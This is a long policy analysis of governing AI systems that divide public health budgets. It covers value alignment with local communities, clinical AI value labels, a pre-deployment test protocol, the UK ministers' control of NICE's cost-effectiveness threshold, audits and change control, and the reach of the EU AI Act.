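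The argument for matching a model's values to those of the people it affects is that they did not elect it. A district in rural India, for example, has no obvious reason to accept priorities that came from an American company's training data. In Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions*, the physician and computer scientist Isaac Kohane argues that developers can and should fine-tune models to reflect differences between communities. His Human Values Project aims to test how well models match local decisions in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

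But human answers can be prejudiced or careless. In the cases about responsibility, people's answers differed little between patients who had known that their habit was dangerous and patients who couldn't have known. Among models without reasoning switched on, the share choosing the less culpable patient was 37.4% when the other patient had known the risk and 12.6% when the other patient couldn't have known. The models' distinction seems easier to defend, but fine-tuning on the human answers could remove it. Fine-tuning could also teach a model people's hostility to drug users, or preferences that the same people would reverse a week later.

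Someone must also choose which people a model should match. The human samples in these studies were mostly Western and educated, and physicians and patients may want different things. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match most people on every question but never reflect minority views.

Human answers are therefore more useful for finding disagreements than as a target for the model. An allocation system should follow the objective that officials have approved. If a council has decided after debate that past drinking should not affect allocation, a model that ignores drinking is working correctly, even if 67.6% of the public would choose differently. If the objective doesn't mention it, a gap between the model's choices and the public's shows that the council still needs to decide whether drinking should count.

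### Labels for clinical AI

Kohane also led *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper that proposes labels to reveal the values in clinical AI tools, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* In one of the paper's examples, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A system tuned for a hospital paid for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned for an insurer recommends physical therapy and waiting. Both recommendations are medically reasonable, but the patient can't see the financial motive behind either.

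The proposed label, called Values In the Model, would have two parts. In the first, developers would state whether they had tuned the system towards a particular viewpoint, such as saving money. The second would report independent tests on a standard set of cases in which values conflict, showing the system's answers alongside those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. A label might show that a product's answers match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. The proposal also calls for logs of what systems do in practice and for regular new cases, since published ones tend to end up in developers' training data.

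Such labels would help a hospital choose between products. No data existed to fill them in when Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, set out to measure how clinical models respond to patients' stated preferences. The audit by Chandak and colleagues now supplies some. Kohane co-wrote both that audit and the rare-disease study, so much of the evidence for labels comes from people connected with the proposal.

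A ministry couldn't tell from a label reporting a preference for justice whether the model favours the sickest patients, equal shares or low costs. The label would also describe the model only as tested, and an operator's instructions or a new version could change the model's behaviour the next day. Most importantly, a label based on advice about individual patients might be a poor guide to how the model would divide a regional budget, so the ministry would have to test that itself.

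### A test to run before use

Suppose the region wants a language model to propose its yearly split. The written objective counts a QALY for the poorest fifth of residents as 1.5 and gives no weight to anyone's past behaviour. An agency could set the pass marks before seeing any results, then test the model as follows.

1. Write about 300 different cases based on the region's own decisions, and keep them from the vendor. In some, the objective should determine the answer. In others, the options should score exactly the same.

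2. Find the weight that the model actually uses. Offer it a choice between 100 QALYs for better-off residents and a smaller number for the poorest fifth, then vary the smaller number. With a weight of 1.5, the model should switch at about 67. If it switches at 50, it is using a weight of 2, and if it switches only at 100, it is ignoring the weight.

3. Change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the programmes, the language of the question, whether a committee or a doctor is deciding, and whether the patients used to drink. Repeat the original cases too, to see how often answers change by chance. If a detail changes none of the 300 answers, it probably affects fewer than 1% of similar cases (the usual 95% limit is 3 ÷ 300).

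4. Change details that should matter, such as doubling a programme's health gain. A model that always gave the same answer would pass the previous step perfectly.

5. Examine the ties. If the model keeps choosing nutrition over mental health when the two score the same, it has a priority that nobody approved.

6. Have the model divide the whole budget in a simulator, with the tools and instructions it would have in real use, and run an ordinary optimiser on the same objective. Compare how much money each programme gets and how many QALYs each group gains.

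The last step will probably be the most informative. If the language model gives mental health $400,000 less than the optimiser does, somebody has to find out why. The difference may reflect a real limit, such as a shortage of therapists, which officials can then add to the objective. If nobody can find a good reason, the agency should let the optimiser propose the split and use the language model only to help explain it.

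## Who should set and hold the objective

A ministry can test a system against an approved objective only if somebody has the authority to approve one. The *objective holder* is the body with authority to set and change the objective. The *operator* is the body or contractor that runs the system day to day.

### Three separate powers

If the region wants health gains for its poorest residents to count for more, there are three jobs to do: choose that value, turn it into a number (such as a weight of 1.5), and run the software that splits the money. An office that did all three could improve its own results by changing the weight. In the earlier choice between hospital and village plans, moving the weight from 2.4 to 2.6 changed which plan won, so an operator who preferred the village plan could get it with what looked like a technical adjustment.

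The powers are hard to separate completely because the numbers depend on value judgements. *We need to talk about values* (Charlton, DiStefano and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four kinds of moral commitment in health priority setting: broad values such as justice, more specific principles, standards that apply across a programme, and judgements about single cases. In its invented example, an agency commits itself to justice, liberty and integrity, then has to decide whether to fund a drug that gives people with a fatal nerve disease an extra 0.15 QALYs. Whoever decides whether severe illness deserves priority, and how much, largely determines the answer, because a commitment to justice alone doesn't settle it.

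An optimiser leaves no room for judgement when it allocates resources, so the person who sets its numbers has more power than the person who writes a committee's guidelines.

### How ministers took over the British threshold

Britain recently moved control of NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold from the expert agency itself to politicians. NICE had no explicit threshold when it began work in 1999. In 2004 it adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, which reflected what its committees had accepted in the past, and only its board could change it, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). The range then stayed the same for over 20 years, so inflation lowered its real value without anyone deciding that it should fall.

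In December 2025 the UK agreed with the United States to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to at least 0.6% over ten years. In return, British medicines and medical devices would be exempt from new American tariffs for three years, as Cooban (2026) reports in *UK-US pharma deal could lead to nearly 230,000 unnecessary deaths in England*. The UK government planned to raise NICE's threshold as part of the agreement, but it had no legal power to order the change.

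Ministers gave themselves that power through the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026. They used the *negative procedure*, under which regulations stay in force unless either House of Parliament votes against them. The UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) records that a minister signed the regulations on 2 March and that they took effect on 24 March. A House of Lords committee complained that the supporting documents had too little information to explain the policy. In April, a joint committee of both Houses reported an "unusual or unexpected use of the enabling power". Members of both Houses tabled motions to stop the regulations, but the motions lapsed when the session ended. A new Commons motion to revoke them had 18 signatures by mid-July (UK Parliament, 2026).

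The new power is formally narrow. Ministers can set the threshold that NICE uses to appraise medicines and other technologies, including treatments for very rare diseases, and NICE no longer has to consult on the resulting changes. But ministers still can't tell NICE what to recommend about a particular product, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2025) explains. NICE's committees also keep some discretion within the threshold range. Under the old range, they could consider uncertainty and innovation when a medicine cost between £20,000 and £30,000 per QALY, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026).

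NICE also keeps control of its discount rate, value set and severity weights, which can matter as much as the threshold. The government's consultation response, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), treats the threshold as public policy and the rest as NICE's methods. But those methods include moral choices too, such as counting one QALY for a dying patient as 1.7.

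Ministers can also influence NICE without giving it a direction. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the health secretary attributes the agreement's early costs mainly to the higher threshold and the new value set (Murray, 2026), although the value set is formally NICE's own method. In July, the Department of Health and Social Care and NICE agreed goals for how NICE should support economic growth (*National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals*, 2026).

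### The reasons and the first results

The government mainly argues that an elected minister should decide what share of the health budget goes to new medicines, and answer for that decision, because it affects trade, investment and jobs, which NICE has no remit to consider. According to the science minister Narayan (2026), British pharmaceutical exports to the United States were worth over £5 billion in 2024, and the American government had announced tariffs of up to 100% on patented medicines.

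NICE accepted the argument. Its chief executive, Jonathan Benger, said it was right for the government to decide how much a tax-funded service spends on health and medicines. But he told the Financial Times that further increases would bring diminishing returns, according to *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* (Edwards, 2026).

The range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY on 31 March 2026. NICE was already recommending 91% of the medicines it evaluated, about 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. By 14 July, Murray had counted nine medicines that NICE would probably have refused under the old range, more than NICE expected in a whole year. Companies may have held back borderline products until the higher range applied, in which case the pace should slow.

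In November the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate is the industry's own, and a count of patients can't show how much health each one gains or who goes without care to fund it.

### What the critics say it will cost

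The critics' best-known figure is 229,000 extra deaths in England by 2036, which Cross and colleagues published in the British Medical Journal in July 2026. They estimated that the agreement would cost the health service an extra £45 billion by 2036. They argued that the service would have to cut other care unless the government added money, and that most of the deaths would be from heart, lung and digestive diseases and cancer.

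The two figures imply one death for roughly every £195,000 taken from other services. If it took twice that amount to cause a death, the estimated death toll would halve. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, a critical appraisal of the estimate, calls this kind of parameter contested and argues that all of the parameter's uncertainty passes into the headline figure.

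Much of the evidence comes from the University of York. In 2015, Karl Claxton and colleagues there used differences in local health spending and death rates to estimate that the health service produced a QALY for about £13,000. Edwards, a health economist, relies on a figure of this size when she argues that the threshold should fall. At £13,000, each QALY gained from a medicine costing £35,000 per QALY would deprive other patients of about 2.7 QALYs. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026), Claxton also led the modelling behind a claim in April that the agreement would cause more deaths than Covid by 2033. Some of the researchers who produced the July estimate also work at York, so these figures don't independently confirm each other.

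Edwards adds a York estimate that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, at about £4,900 each. The estimate is a good argument for spending more on prevention, but it probably overstates what the agreement displaces, because the health service spends only about 5% of its money on prevention and might not have spent the £3 billion there.

Murray rejects the estimate of deaths. He points out that Cross and colleagues assume spending on new medicines would have stayed at 0.3% of GDP without the agreement, although it has tended to rise. This is a fair objection. If spending would have reached 0.4% by 2036 anyway, the agreement would account for only two-thirds of that year's increase. He also objects that the estimate leaves out the patients who benefit from the new medicines.

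His claim that the money need not come from front-line services is less convincing for the next few years. He expects the agreement to cost about £1 billion in England over the current spending period, but he says the government finalised it after settling the health budget. Unless the Treasury adds money, the health service will have about £1 billion less for other things. After that period, whether his claim holds depends on budgets that ministers haven't set.

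The estimate of deaths covers the whole spending commitment, so it doesn't show what the higher threshold would do on its own. Companies will also pay smaller rebates on branded medicines, because the agreement caps the main rebate rate at 15% until the end of 2028, according to the UK government's *NHS patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes to medicines* (2026). One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought neither the threshold nor the value set was likely to have dramatic consequences, but that the value set might matter more.

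The critics' other complaint is that NICE has lost independence. The government received 203 replies to its consultation, and 76% of respondents opposed ending NICE's duty to consult. Of those replying for a business, 89% wanted the ministers' power to cover all NICE guidance on spending, compared with 13% (6 of 47) of people giving personal views. Some respondents wanted ministers to control other methods too, including the discount rate.

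Respondents chose whether to reply, so these percentages don't measure public opinion. But they suggest that companies expected ministers to be easier to persuade than NICE, although some said they simply wanted consistent rules. The dispute has also moved towards the courts. In May, the campaigner Dearden (2026) announced a legal challenge in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*.

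### The same change inside an allocation system

NICE's higher threshold affects care gradually. Committees apply it to one product at a time, and NICE doesn't routinely reopen old decisions, according to a NICE board paper (2025). Local managers then find the money, often by trimming services that no NICE committee discussed.

An allocation system would compare every use of its budget in its next run. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system divides a fixed budget and the money runs out at services costing £20,000 per QALY. Raising a written threshold would change nothing, because the budget would already be spent. To favour new medicines as the British change does, a minister would have to tell the system to count each QALY from them as more than one, perhaps as 1.25.

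Ten new medicines that cost £22,000 per QALY, at £11 million each, would then overtake existing services that cost £18,000 per QALY:

| | Cost | QALYs | Score with the new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten new medicines | £110 million | 5,000 | 6,250 |
| Existing services they replace | £110 million | 6,111 | 6,111 |

The system would make all ten swaps at once. Its score would rise by 139, while the population lost 1,111 QALYs. If NICE made the swaps, patients' groups could object at each of ten appraisals, and the public might notice the pattern after two or three. With the system, they would have only one chance to object, before the weight changed.

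A single weight would therefore be an attractive target for lobbying. Getting it raised would strengthen the case for every new medicine a company makes, whereas persuading a NICE committee to accept one medicine gains the company only one sale. A limit on how much money any service can lose in a year would slow the damage and give officials time to reverse it.

### Comparing the possible holders

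Six kinds of body could plausibly hold some of the power. A *citizens' assembly* is a panel of residents, usually chosen by lot, who meet to deliberate. The ratings below are judgements about typical institutions, so a badly run agency could easily do worse than a good minister.

| Body | Mandate | Expertise | Resistance to lobbying | Continuity | Removability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Strong, because voters elect it | Low without advisers | Moderate: lobbyists have to persuade many people, partly in public | Moderate: laws last, but majorities change | Voters can replace members at elections |
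| Minister | Strong if parliament can question the decision | Moderate, through officials | Weak: there is one office to persuade, with other goals to trade against health | Low | A prime minister can dismiss a minister in a day |
| Arm's-length agency | Indirect, through the law that created it | High | Fairly strong if its funding and leadership are secure | High, sometimes to the point of inertia | Slow: ministers replace the board or parliament changes the law |
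| Clinical body | Weak outside medicine | High on treatments, lower on budgets | Weak where members' own specialties would gain | High | Usually only members can remove its leaders |
| Citizens' assembly | Moderate: members resemble the public, but nobody elected them | Low at first, and dependent on briefings | Strong against outside companies, weak against whoever writes the briefings | Low, because it disbands | It ends by itself, with nobody left to answer for the result |
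| Vendor | None | High on software | Weak: it has its own commercial interests | Lasts as long as the contract | Difficult if nobody else can run the system |

Mandate matters most for *choosing values*, which favours the legislature. A citizens' assembly could help by considering trade-offs that politicians would rather avoid, but someone whom voters can remove should decide whether to accept its advice. A minister can also choose values, though British experience shows how easily other government business, such as trade, enters the decision. That is a fault if an objective for health spending should exclude trade. If the objective should include trade, the specification should state how much health the government would give up for it.

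*Setting the numbers* requires more expertise and patience, so an agency seems best suited to it. An agency can update a value set or correct a faulty estimate without waiting for an election. But if left alone, it may avoid dealing with an awkward number for decades, as NICE did with its threshold. Clinicians should estimate how well treatments work and check whether a plan is safe, as they did in Oregon and Thailand. They have no special authority on how a year of depression compares with a road death, and a cardiologist asked to vote on the weight for heart disease would have a conflict of interest.

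*Running the system* is mostly a technical job that a vendor or a public agency could do well, but a legislature or citizens' assembly could not. A minister should not do it either, because a minister who can adjust individual results can get the outcomes they want without openly changing the objective.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a test for decisions of this kind in 1997, called *accountability for reasonableness*. They started from the fact that people disagree about how to ration care and that no moral theory has settled the argument. They therefore looked for a procedure that even the losers could accept as fair. It has four conditions:

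1. *Publicity*: the decision-maker publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
2. *Relevance*: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs within a limited budget.
3. *Revision and appeals*: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-maker can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
4. *Enforcement*: somebody makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

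The threshold change only partly meets these conditions. Ministers published their reasons, but Murray declined to give a parliamentary committee the full modelling of later costs, even in confidence. He argued that long forecasts were unreliable and that disclosure could weaken the government in negotiations. The second reason may well be true, but it would apply to almost any objective that the government had used in bargaining. The impact assessment for the regulations contained no costs either, because officials reasoned that the power would have no costs or other effects until it was used. BMJ Group's *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* calls for the missing analysis.

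People will disagree about relevance. A patient who loses a clinic appointment could accept that another patient needed the money more, but might not accept that a drug exporter did. The government could reply that exports bring in taxes that pay for clinics. Cross and colleagues doubt that much of the benefit will stay in Britain, which imports more medicines than it exports. They expect the yearly cost to exceed the value of all British medicine exports to the United States by 2031.

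The government has removed the duty to consult, though it intends to engage with interested parties before using the power again. In *Medical Treatments*, the health minister Ahmed (2026) was asked how Parliament and the public would scrutinise changes to the threshold. He cited a written statement, letters to two committee chairs, and talks with NICE, the health service and industry, but did not mention a vote.

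People with a rare disease will lose almost any vote against people with a common one, and voters don't have to give them a reason. Daniels and Sabin's conditions, known as accountability for reasonableness, would require the council to explain why these patients' treatment ranks low and to reconsider if its evidence was wrong. The conditions also apply between elections, which matters if a system moves money every month.

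Publishing an optimiser's formula would satisfy only part of the publicity condition. Residents who read that the poorest fifth have a weight of 1.5 still wouldn't know why the council rejected 1.2 or 3.

The main criticism is that a fair procedure can produce an unfair result. Charlton and colleagues note that health agencies have widely adopted Daniels and Sabin's approach, but argue that the reasons for a decision must also be morally defensible. A council could publish its objective, explain that it wants the most health for the money and hear every appeal, yet still rank patients with a long-term disability last every time. The relevance condition wouldn't prevent this, because fair-minded people do think total health is relevant.

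Defenders of the procedure can answer that nobody would need it if everyone agreed on what a fair result was. This answers a critic who wants a complete theory of fair allocation, but people can agree that a few results are unacceptable while disagreeing about the rest. The region could write those few into the objective as limits and use the procedure to settle the weights.

### When the vendor holds the objective

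A vendor can end up choosing values without being authorised to. Suppose the council approves a weight of 1.5 for the poorest fifth and buys software to apply it. The software also needs a discount rate, a value set, a way to estimate benefits where data are missing and a rule for ties. If the council hasn't specified these, the vendor's engineers will choose them, and each could move more money than the weight the council debated. The American care programmes that used predicted cost in place of illness had a similar problem because a developer had chosen the label.

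Trade secrets make choices about the objective hard to find. A vendor has a legitimate interest in keeping its search method from competitors, since fewer companies might invest without some protection, but that interest doesn't extend to the objective. The council can publish the formula, weights, limits and data sources while the vendor keeps the code that searches for the best plan. Another company could then score the vendor's plan against the published objective and look for a better one. If the vendor refuses to let the objective be published, the public can't know what the system is maximising.

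How a vendor is paid matters as much as secrecy. A vendor paid by the number of treatments delivered would gain from settings that favour quick, cheap treatments. One paid a share of savings, as in Medicare's WISeR programme, would gain when patients receive less care. A vendor that also sells medicines or hospital software could profit if the system directs money to those products. A fixed fee removes some of these incentives, although the vendor would still want a system that nobody else could operate.

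The contract should therefore give the council ownership of the objective, the test cases and the record of past decisions, in a form that another operator can use. It should also require written approval for every default setting. Otherwise the council may have the legal right to dismiss the vendor but be unable to run its health budget without it.

### Three workable divisions of power

*Parliament approves the main weights, an agency sets the remaining numbers, and a separate operator runs the system.* The agency would show members several sets of weights and the budget each produces, and members would then vote for one. Oregon did something similar when its legislature decided how far down a commission's list the money would go. This arrangement gives the weights the clearest mandate, but members may not study the figures closely, and a hasty compromise could stay in force for years.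 Members may also add so many limits to protect hospitals in their own districts that the optimiser has little left to decide.

*A minister sets a few named numbers and an agency controls the rest.* This is close to the new British arrangement, and it lets the minister respond quickly to an epidemic or a budget cut. It would be safer if each ministerial direction expired after three years and could take effect only after a published estimate of who would lose care and a parliamentary vote. Even then, a minister could trade health for something else and rely on a loyal majority to approve it. An agency whose leaders depend on the minister for their jobs may also adjust its own numbers without waiting for a direction.

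*An agency holds the objective within limits set by law, and a citizens' assembly reviews it every few years.* The law would state the purpose, forbid certain results and give the agency secure funding. The assembly could require the agency to reconsider a weight and reply in public. If the two still disagreed, parliament would decide. This arrangement offers the best protection from lobbying and sudden changes. Its weakness is that voters who disliked the results would have nobody they could quickly remove. The agency could also steer the assembly through its choice of experts and questions, so another body would need to organise the review.

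For the region's first system, having parliament approve the main weights seems best. The budget changes only once a year, so there is time for a vote, and choosing among child nutrition, mental health and road safety depends more on values than on specialist knowledge. A system that reallocates staff or medicines every week would need an agency with more freedom to adjust the weights.

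## Auditing the system and controlling changes to it

Even if parliament has approved the weights, somebody has to check that the operator's software uses them and that the results are acceptable. An *audit* is a check by people who neither set the objective nor run the system. The first auditors of a system that allocates a whole health budget would have to adapt methods used to audit narrower systems.

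### Checking the formula and replaying past years

The auditor first obtains the written objective and its history, including every earlier version, who approved each change and why. The history should also cover versions that the operator tried and discarded. If the operator ran 30 sets of weights and showed the council only the one that favoured hospitals, the auditor could not tell from the final document.

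The auditor then scores a few plans by hand and compares the results with the software's scores. If a QALY for the poorest fifth counts as 1.5, a plan that produces 100 QALYs for them and 700 for everyone else should score 850. A score of 800 would mean that the software is not applying the weight.

Next, the auditor runs a *replay*, which gives the system only the data that officials had at the start of, say, 2022, has it divide that year's money, and repeats this for several other years. The replay must exclude later corrections to hospital records. It must also exclude models trained on data from later years, because that data would include the results the models are supposed to predict. The heart-transplant simulation had this weakness.

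A replay is good at catching absurd plans, such as one that needs 200 therapists in a district with 40. It can also test forecasts for programmes that received money. But if the region spent $3 million on road safety in 2022 and the system would have spent $5 million, the records can help show what the $3 million achieved, but not what the other $2 million would have done. So if a vendor claims that a replay proves its system would have saved 400 lives, much of that figure is a model's estimate.

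### When the weight picks the winner

The auditor then varies the weights. Suppose the council scores each plan from 0 to 1 on health and on equity, and has approved a weight of 0.70 on health and 0.30 on equity:

| Plan | Health | Equity | Score with 0.70 on health | Score with 0.65 on health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

At the approved health weight of 0.70, plan P scores 0.70 × 1.0 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76 and ranks above plan Q. At 0.65, Q ranks above P. P scores 0.2 higher than Q on health and 0.4 lower on equity, so the plans tie when health has twice the weight of equity, at a health weight of about 0.667. The approved weight is only about 0.033 above that point.

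A survey could easily be wrong by that much. In the heart-transplant survey, 26 people's answers on the most important outcome had a standard deviation of 0.17, so their average has a standard error of 0.17 ÷ √26, which is also about 0.033. With 100 people, the 95% margin of error would shrink to about 0.033, but a larger sample wouldn't correct a badly worded question.

Small errors in the estimates matter just as much. If P's true health score is 0.97 instead of 1.0, P scores 0.739 and loses to Q even at the approved weight. An auditor should therefore vary the main estimates and the limits along with the weights.

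The two plans nearly tie, so the choice of weight decides which one wins. A weight of 0.70 may still be right, but the council should give the public a reason for it. Saying that health matters more than equity isn't enough, because a weight of 0.65 also puts health first. The council would have to explain why P's extra health justifies its worse result on equity, and residents should see both plans before the council votes. The choice of weight would be much less contentious if P won at every weight from 0.40 to 0.90.

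### Comparing groups and places

A plan can raise a region's total health while health in one district gets worse. The auditor therefore compares people's health, not just the system's score, by district, income, age, sex and disability, using data that the operator didn't use to build the system. The auditor also looks for proxy failures, such as a label that measures spending instead of illness.

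Chance alone would produce about two apparent problems in 40 comparisons at the usual 5% cut-off. A small district with 20 deaths in one year could easily have 26 in the next even if its care stayed the same. The auditor should name the most important comparisons beforehand, combine several years of data for small districts, and check any unexpected result against new data before calling it a fault.

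### From a parallel run to limited use

In a *parallel run*, the system proposes allocations while officials divide the money as usual. Someone outside the budget office should keep the proposals sealed until the officials have decided. Otherwise the officials may copy the proposals, which would make the system's choices and their own look more alike than they are. A parallel run can reveal problems that don't show up in a replay, such as data that arrive after the budget deadline.

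A yearly budget provides only one comparison a year, whereas a weekly list of phone calls provides 52. The region could get more comparisons by having the officials and the system separately divide several invented budgets. Where their splits differ widely, the auditor asks both for the reason. The officials may know that a clinic is about to lose its only psychiatrist, or they may be repeating last year's split.

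A parallel run can't measure the system's effect on health, because nobody's care changes during it. Measuring that effect requires limited use of the system, preferably in districts chosen at random, as in Sierra Leone. The council might first write down what would end the trial, such as a rise in missed emergency appointments, and then let the system move up to 5% of each programme's money.

Once the system is in use, the auditor compares results with forecasts every few months and looks at how often officials override the system. As in Sierra Leone, a low rate of overrides doesn't show whether anybody checks the proposals. The auditor can test this by inserting a few deliberately faulty proposals, such as one that closes a district's only clinic, and counting how many the officials catch. A safeguard must ensure that no money can move during the test.

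Permission to use the system should expire on a fixed date, perhaps after two years. The operator would then have to make the case for renewal, and opponents wouldn't have to prove harm to get the system switched off. The region also has to be able to manage without the system. Officials who haven't divided a budget themselves for five years may have forgotten how, so they should practise doing so every year.

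### Who could do the audit

An auditor needs access to the code, the data and the record of past decisions, and must be able to run the system with different settings. A demonstration by the vendor is not enough. Obermeyer and colleagues needed unusual access to find the bias in the American care programme. The contract should grant this access from the start, including secure access to patient records, because a vendor has little reason to offer it after a dispute begins.

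Auditing the system requires broader skills than software testing. A team would need a health economist, a statistician, an engineer, clinicians, and somebody who knows the local services. Without that local knowledge, the auditors might not notice that a plan relies on a clinic that opens only one day a week.

An auditor's independence depends partly on its funding. An auditor whose budget comes from the operator, or whose next contract depends on a favorable report, has a reason to be lenient. Parliament could set the budget for several years, appoint the auditor for a fixed term, and let it publish anything except patients' private data without the ministry's permission.

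A national audit office fits these conditions best. It usually reports to parliament, has legal powers to obtain documents, and has experience checking whether public money achieved its purpose. It will probably have to hire people who understand health models. Its powers may not extend to political choices. Britain's National Audit Office, for example, is not allowed to question the merits of a policy objective. It could still report that a plan ranks first only when health has a weight above 0.667, and leave parliament to decide whether that weight is right.

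A health regulator knows more about unsafe care and can send inspectors to clinics, but it may answer to the same minister who chose the weights. A private firm can often assemble engineers quickly but may also sell services to the vendors it audits. It is probably best for the audit office to lead, while the regulator checks clinical safety and a firm runs technical tests under a contract that the audit office pays for and controls.

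### Which changes need fresh approval

An audit applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. *Change control* is the set of rules for deciding which later changes the operator can make alone and which need approval.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is for federal departments that automate decisions about people, treats an existing system as new if a department upgrades its analytical capabilities, applies it to a different population, or uses it for another service. A system doesn't count as new after maintenance, security patches, a move to another host, or retraining that doesn't significantly affect the analysis.

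A new weight isn't on either list. The lists aren't complete, and the general rule covers changes in scope or functionality that could affect a decision, so a department ought to treat a new weight as significant. But an operator could describe it as a change of settings. The rules for an allocation system should name weights explicitly, because changing one weight can move more money than replacing the forecasting model.

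| Change | Who should approve it | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| A weight, limit, discount rate or value set | The objective holder, in public | The old and new budgets side by side, and the weight at which the plan switches |
| Another year of data from the same sources | The operator, unless the plan moves more money than an agreed amount | Missing records, sudden jumps and the usual test cases |
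| A new data source or a new definition of an illness | The objective holder, on the auditor's advice | Results by group and place |
| A retrained forecast or a new version of a language model | The operator if the results barely move, otherwise the objective holder | A replay of the same past years with both versions |
| A new population or service, or permission to act without prior approval | The objective holder, after a new audit | Every stage, including a parallel run |
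| A security patch | The operator, immediately | The test cases, straight after installation |

The operator should compare each change with the last version the auditor examined, not with the previous day's version. Otherwise ten small changes could add up to a large one without any of them needing approval.

The operator should also apply changes one at a time. Suppose new data, a new model and a new weight all arrive in January, and mental health loses $400,000. The operator can rerun the budget with only the new data, then add the model, then the weight. If the first two steps together remove $50,000 and the third removes $350,000, the council knows that most of the loss comes from the weight it chose. The order of the steps can affect these figures, so the operator should try several orders when a change is disputed.

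A vendor that hosts a language model may replace or withdraw a version on its own schedule, so the contract should let the region keep the approved version long enough to test its successor. An epidemic may justify a new weight in the objective overnight, but an emergency change should expire after perhaps 30 days unless the objective holder confirms it.

### Whether European law covers a regional budget

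Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including two that matter for health allocation. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. Point 5(d) covers systems used for emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency services, and the triage of emergency patients.

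In May 2026 the European Commission consulted on how to apply the list, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the guidance was due by 2 February, that it covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on the resulting duties will follow. The Commission's *Essential Services* gives worked examples, but none concerns dividing a health budget between regions or programmes.

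| Use of an AI system | Likely position | Reason or nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing limited home-care hours among eligible people | High-risk | The Commission gives this example |
| Ordering patients in an emergency department | High-risk | The Commission gives this example, for systems that don't assess patients clinically |
| Estimating recovery times to manage hospital beds | Outside point 5(d) | The Commission gives this example |
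| Sending ambulance crews to particular districts in an emergency | Probably high-risk | A system that recommends where to send staff during a wildfire is high-risk |
| Dividing a yearly budget between regions, or between nutrition, mental health and road safety | Probably outside | No decision about a particular person's eligibility |

There is a fairly strong case that the yearly budget falls outside Annex III. Point 5(a) covers the eligibility of natural persons, and a region isn't one. The Commission likewise excludes a system that assesses companies' claims for reimbursement, because no natural person is applying. Modulos, which sells compliance software, quotes the draft guidelines as describing Annex III as "an exhaustive list", so a court would have little room to add a use because it seemed important.

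A lawyer could argue that software is high-risk if it cuts a district's mental health budget, because the cut reduces people's services, but this argument would probably fail unless the software also decided who lost treatment. The preamble to the Act does describe essential services broadly, as those people need to take a full part in society or improve their lives. But *Essential Services Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, distinguishes this description from the provisions that make a system high-risk.

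The wildfire example concerns where crews go, not who is eligible for help, so it shows that a system can be high-risk without ranking named people. Strict rules could therefore apply to a system that moves ambulance crews between districts as emergencies arise, but not to one that moves 10 million dollars between the same districts each year. Even in emergencies, the draft may exempt preparatory tools that only supply information for a commander to evaluate.

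SAHELI, the system that chose which Indian mothers to phone, is harder to classify. The Commission leaves out systems that identify people who need preventive care, but only if nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude those people. Ranking mothers for a limited number of calls would fail that condition. If a European health authority ran such a programme, its classification would depend on whether the calls were an essential service, which is unclear from the examples.

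Combining several uses in one product can change which rules apply to them. The law firm Osborne Clarke reads the draft as making a whole combined system high-risk if one module has a use listed in Annex III. On that reading, a ministry that bought one product to divide regional budgets and ration home-care hours would have to follow the strict rules for both uses. It could avoid those rules for the budget by buying two separate products, but residents would be no safer.

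Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system under point 5 of Annex III will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 of the Act requires them to describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must also assign people to oversee the system and register it in an EU database, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Annex III high risk AI categories sector guide* explains. If allocating a regional budget falls outside Annex III, none of these duties applies.

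Even for systems on the list, the main duties will not apply for more than a year. The EU has moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to Validaitor, another seller of compliance software. The Act mostly exempts systems already in service when the rules start, until somebody significantly changes their design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A ministry that installed a system in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to classify every change before August 2030 as minor.

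Leaving budgets out is defensible, since parliaments already control them and ministries have divided them with spreadsheets for decades without a special law. But the number of people affected is a reason to include them. A biased ranking might wrongly deny home care to 50 people, while a wrong weight in a budget could close a service used by 5,000. Those 5,000 would also find it harder to appeal individually, because none of them would receive a decision addressed to them. A law could fill this gap by requiring an audit of any system that divides more than a set amount of public money, whether or not it handles anyone's name.

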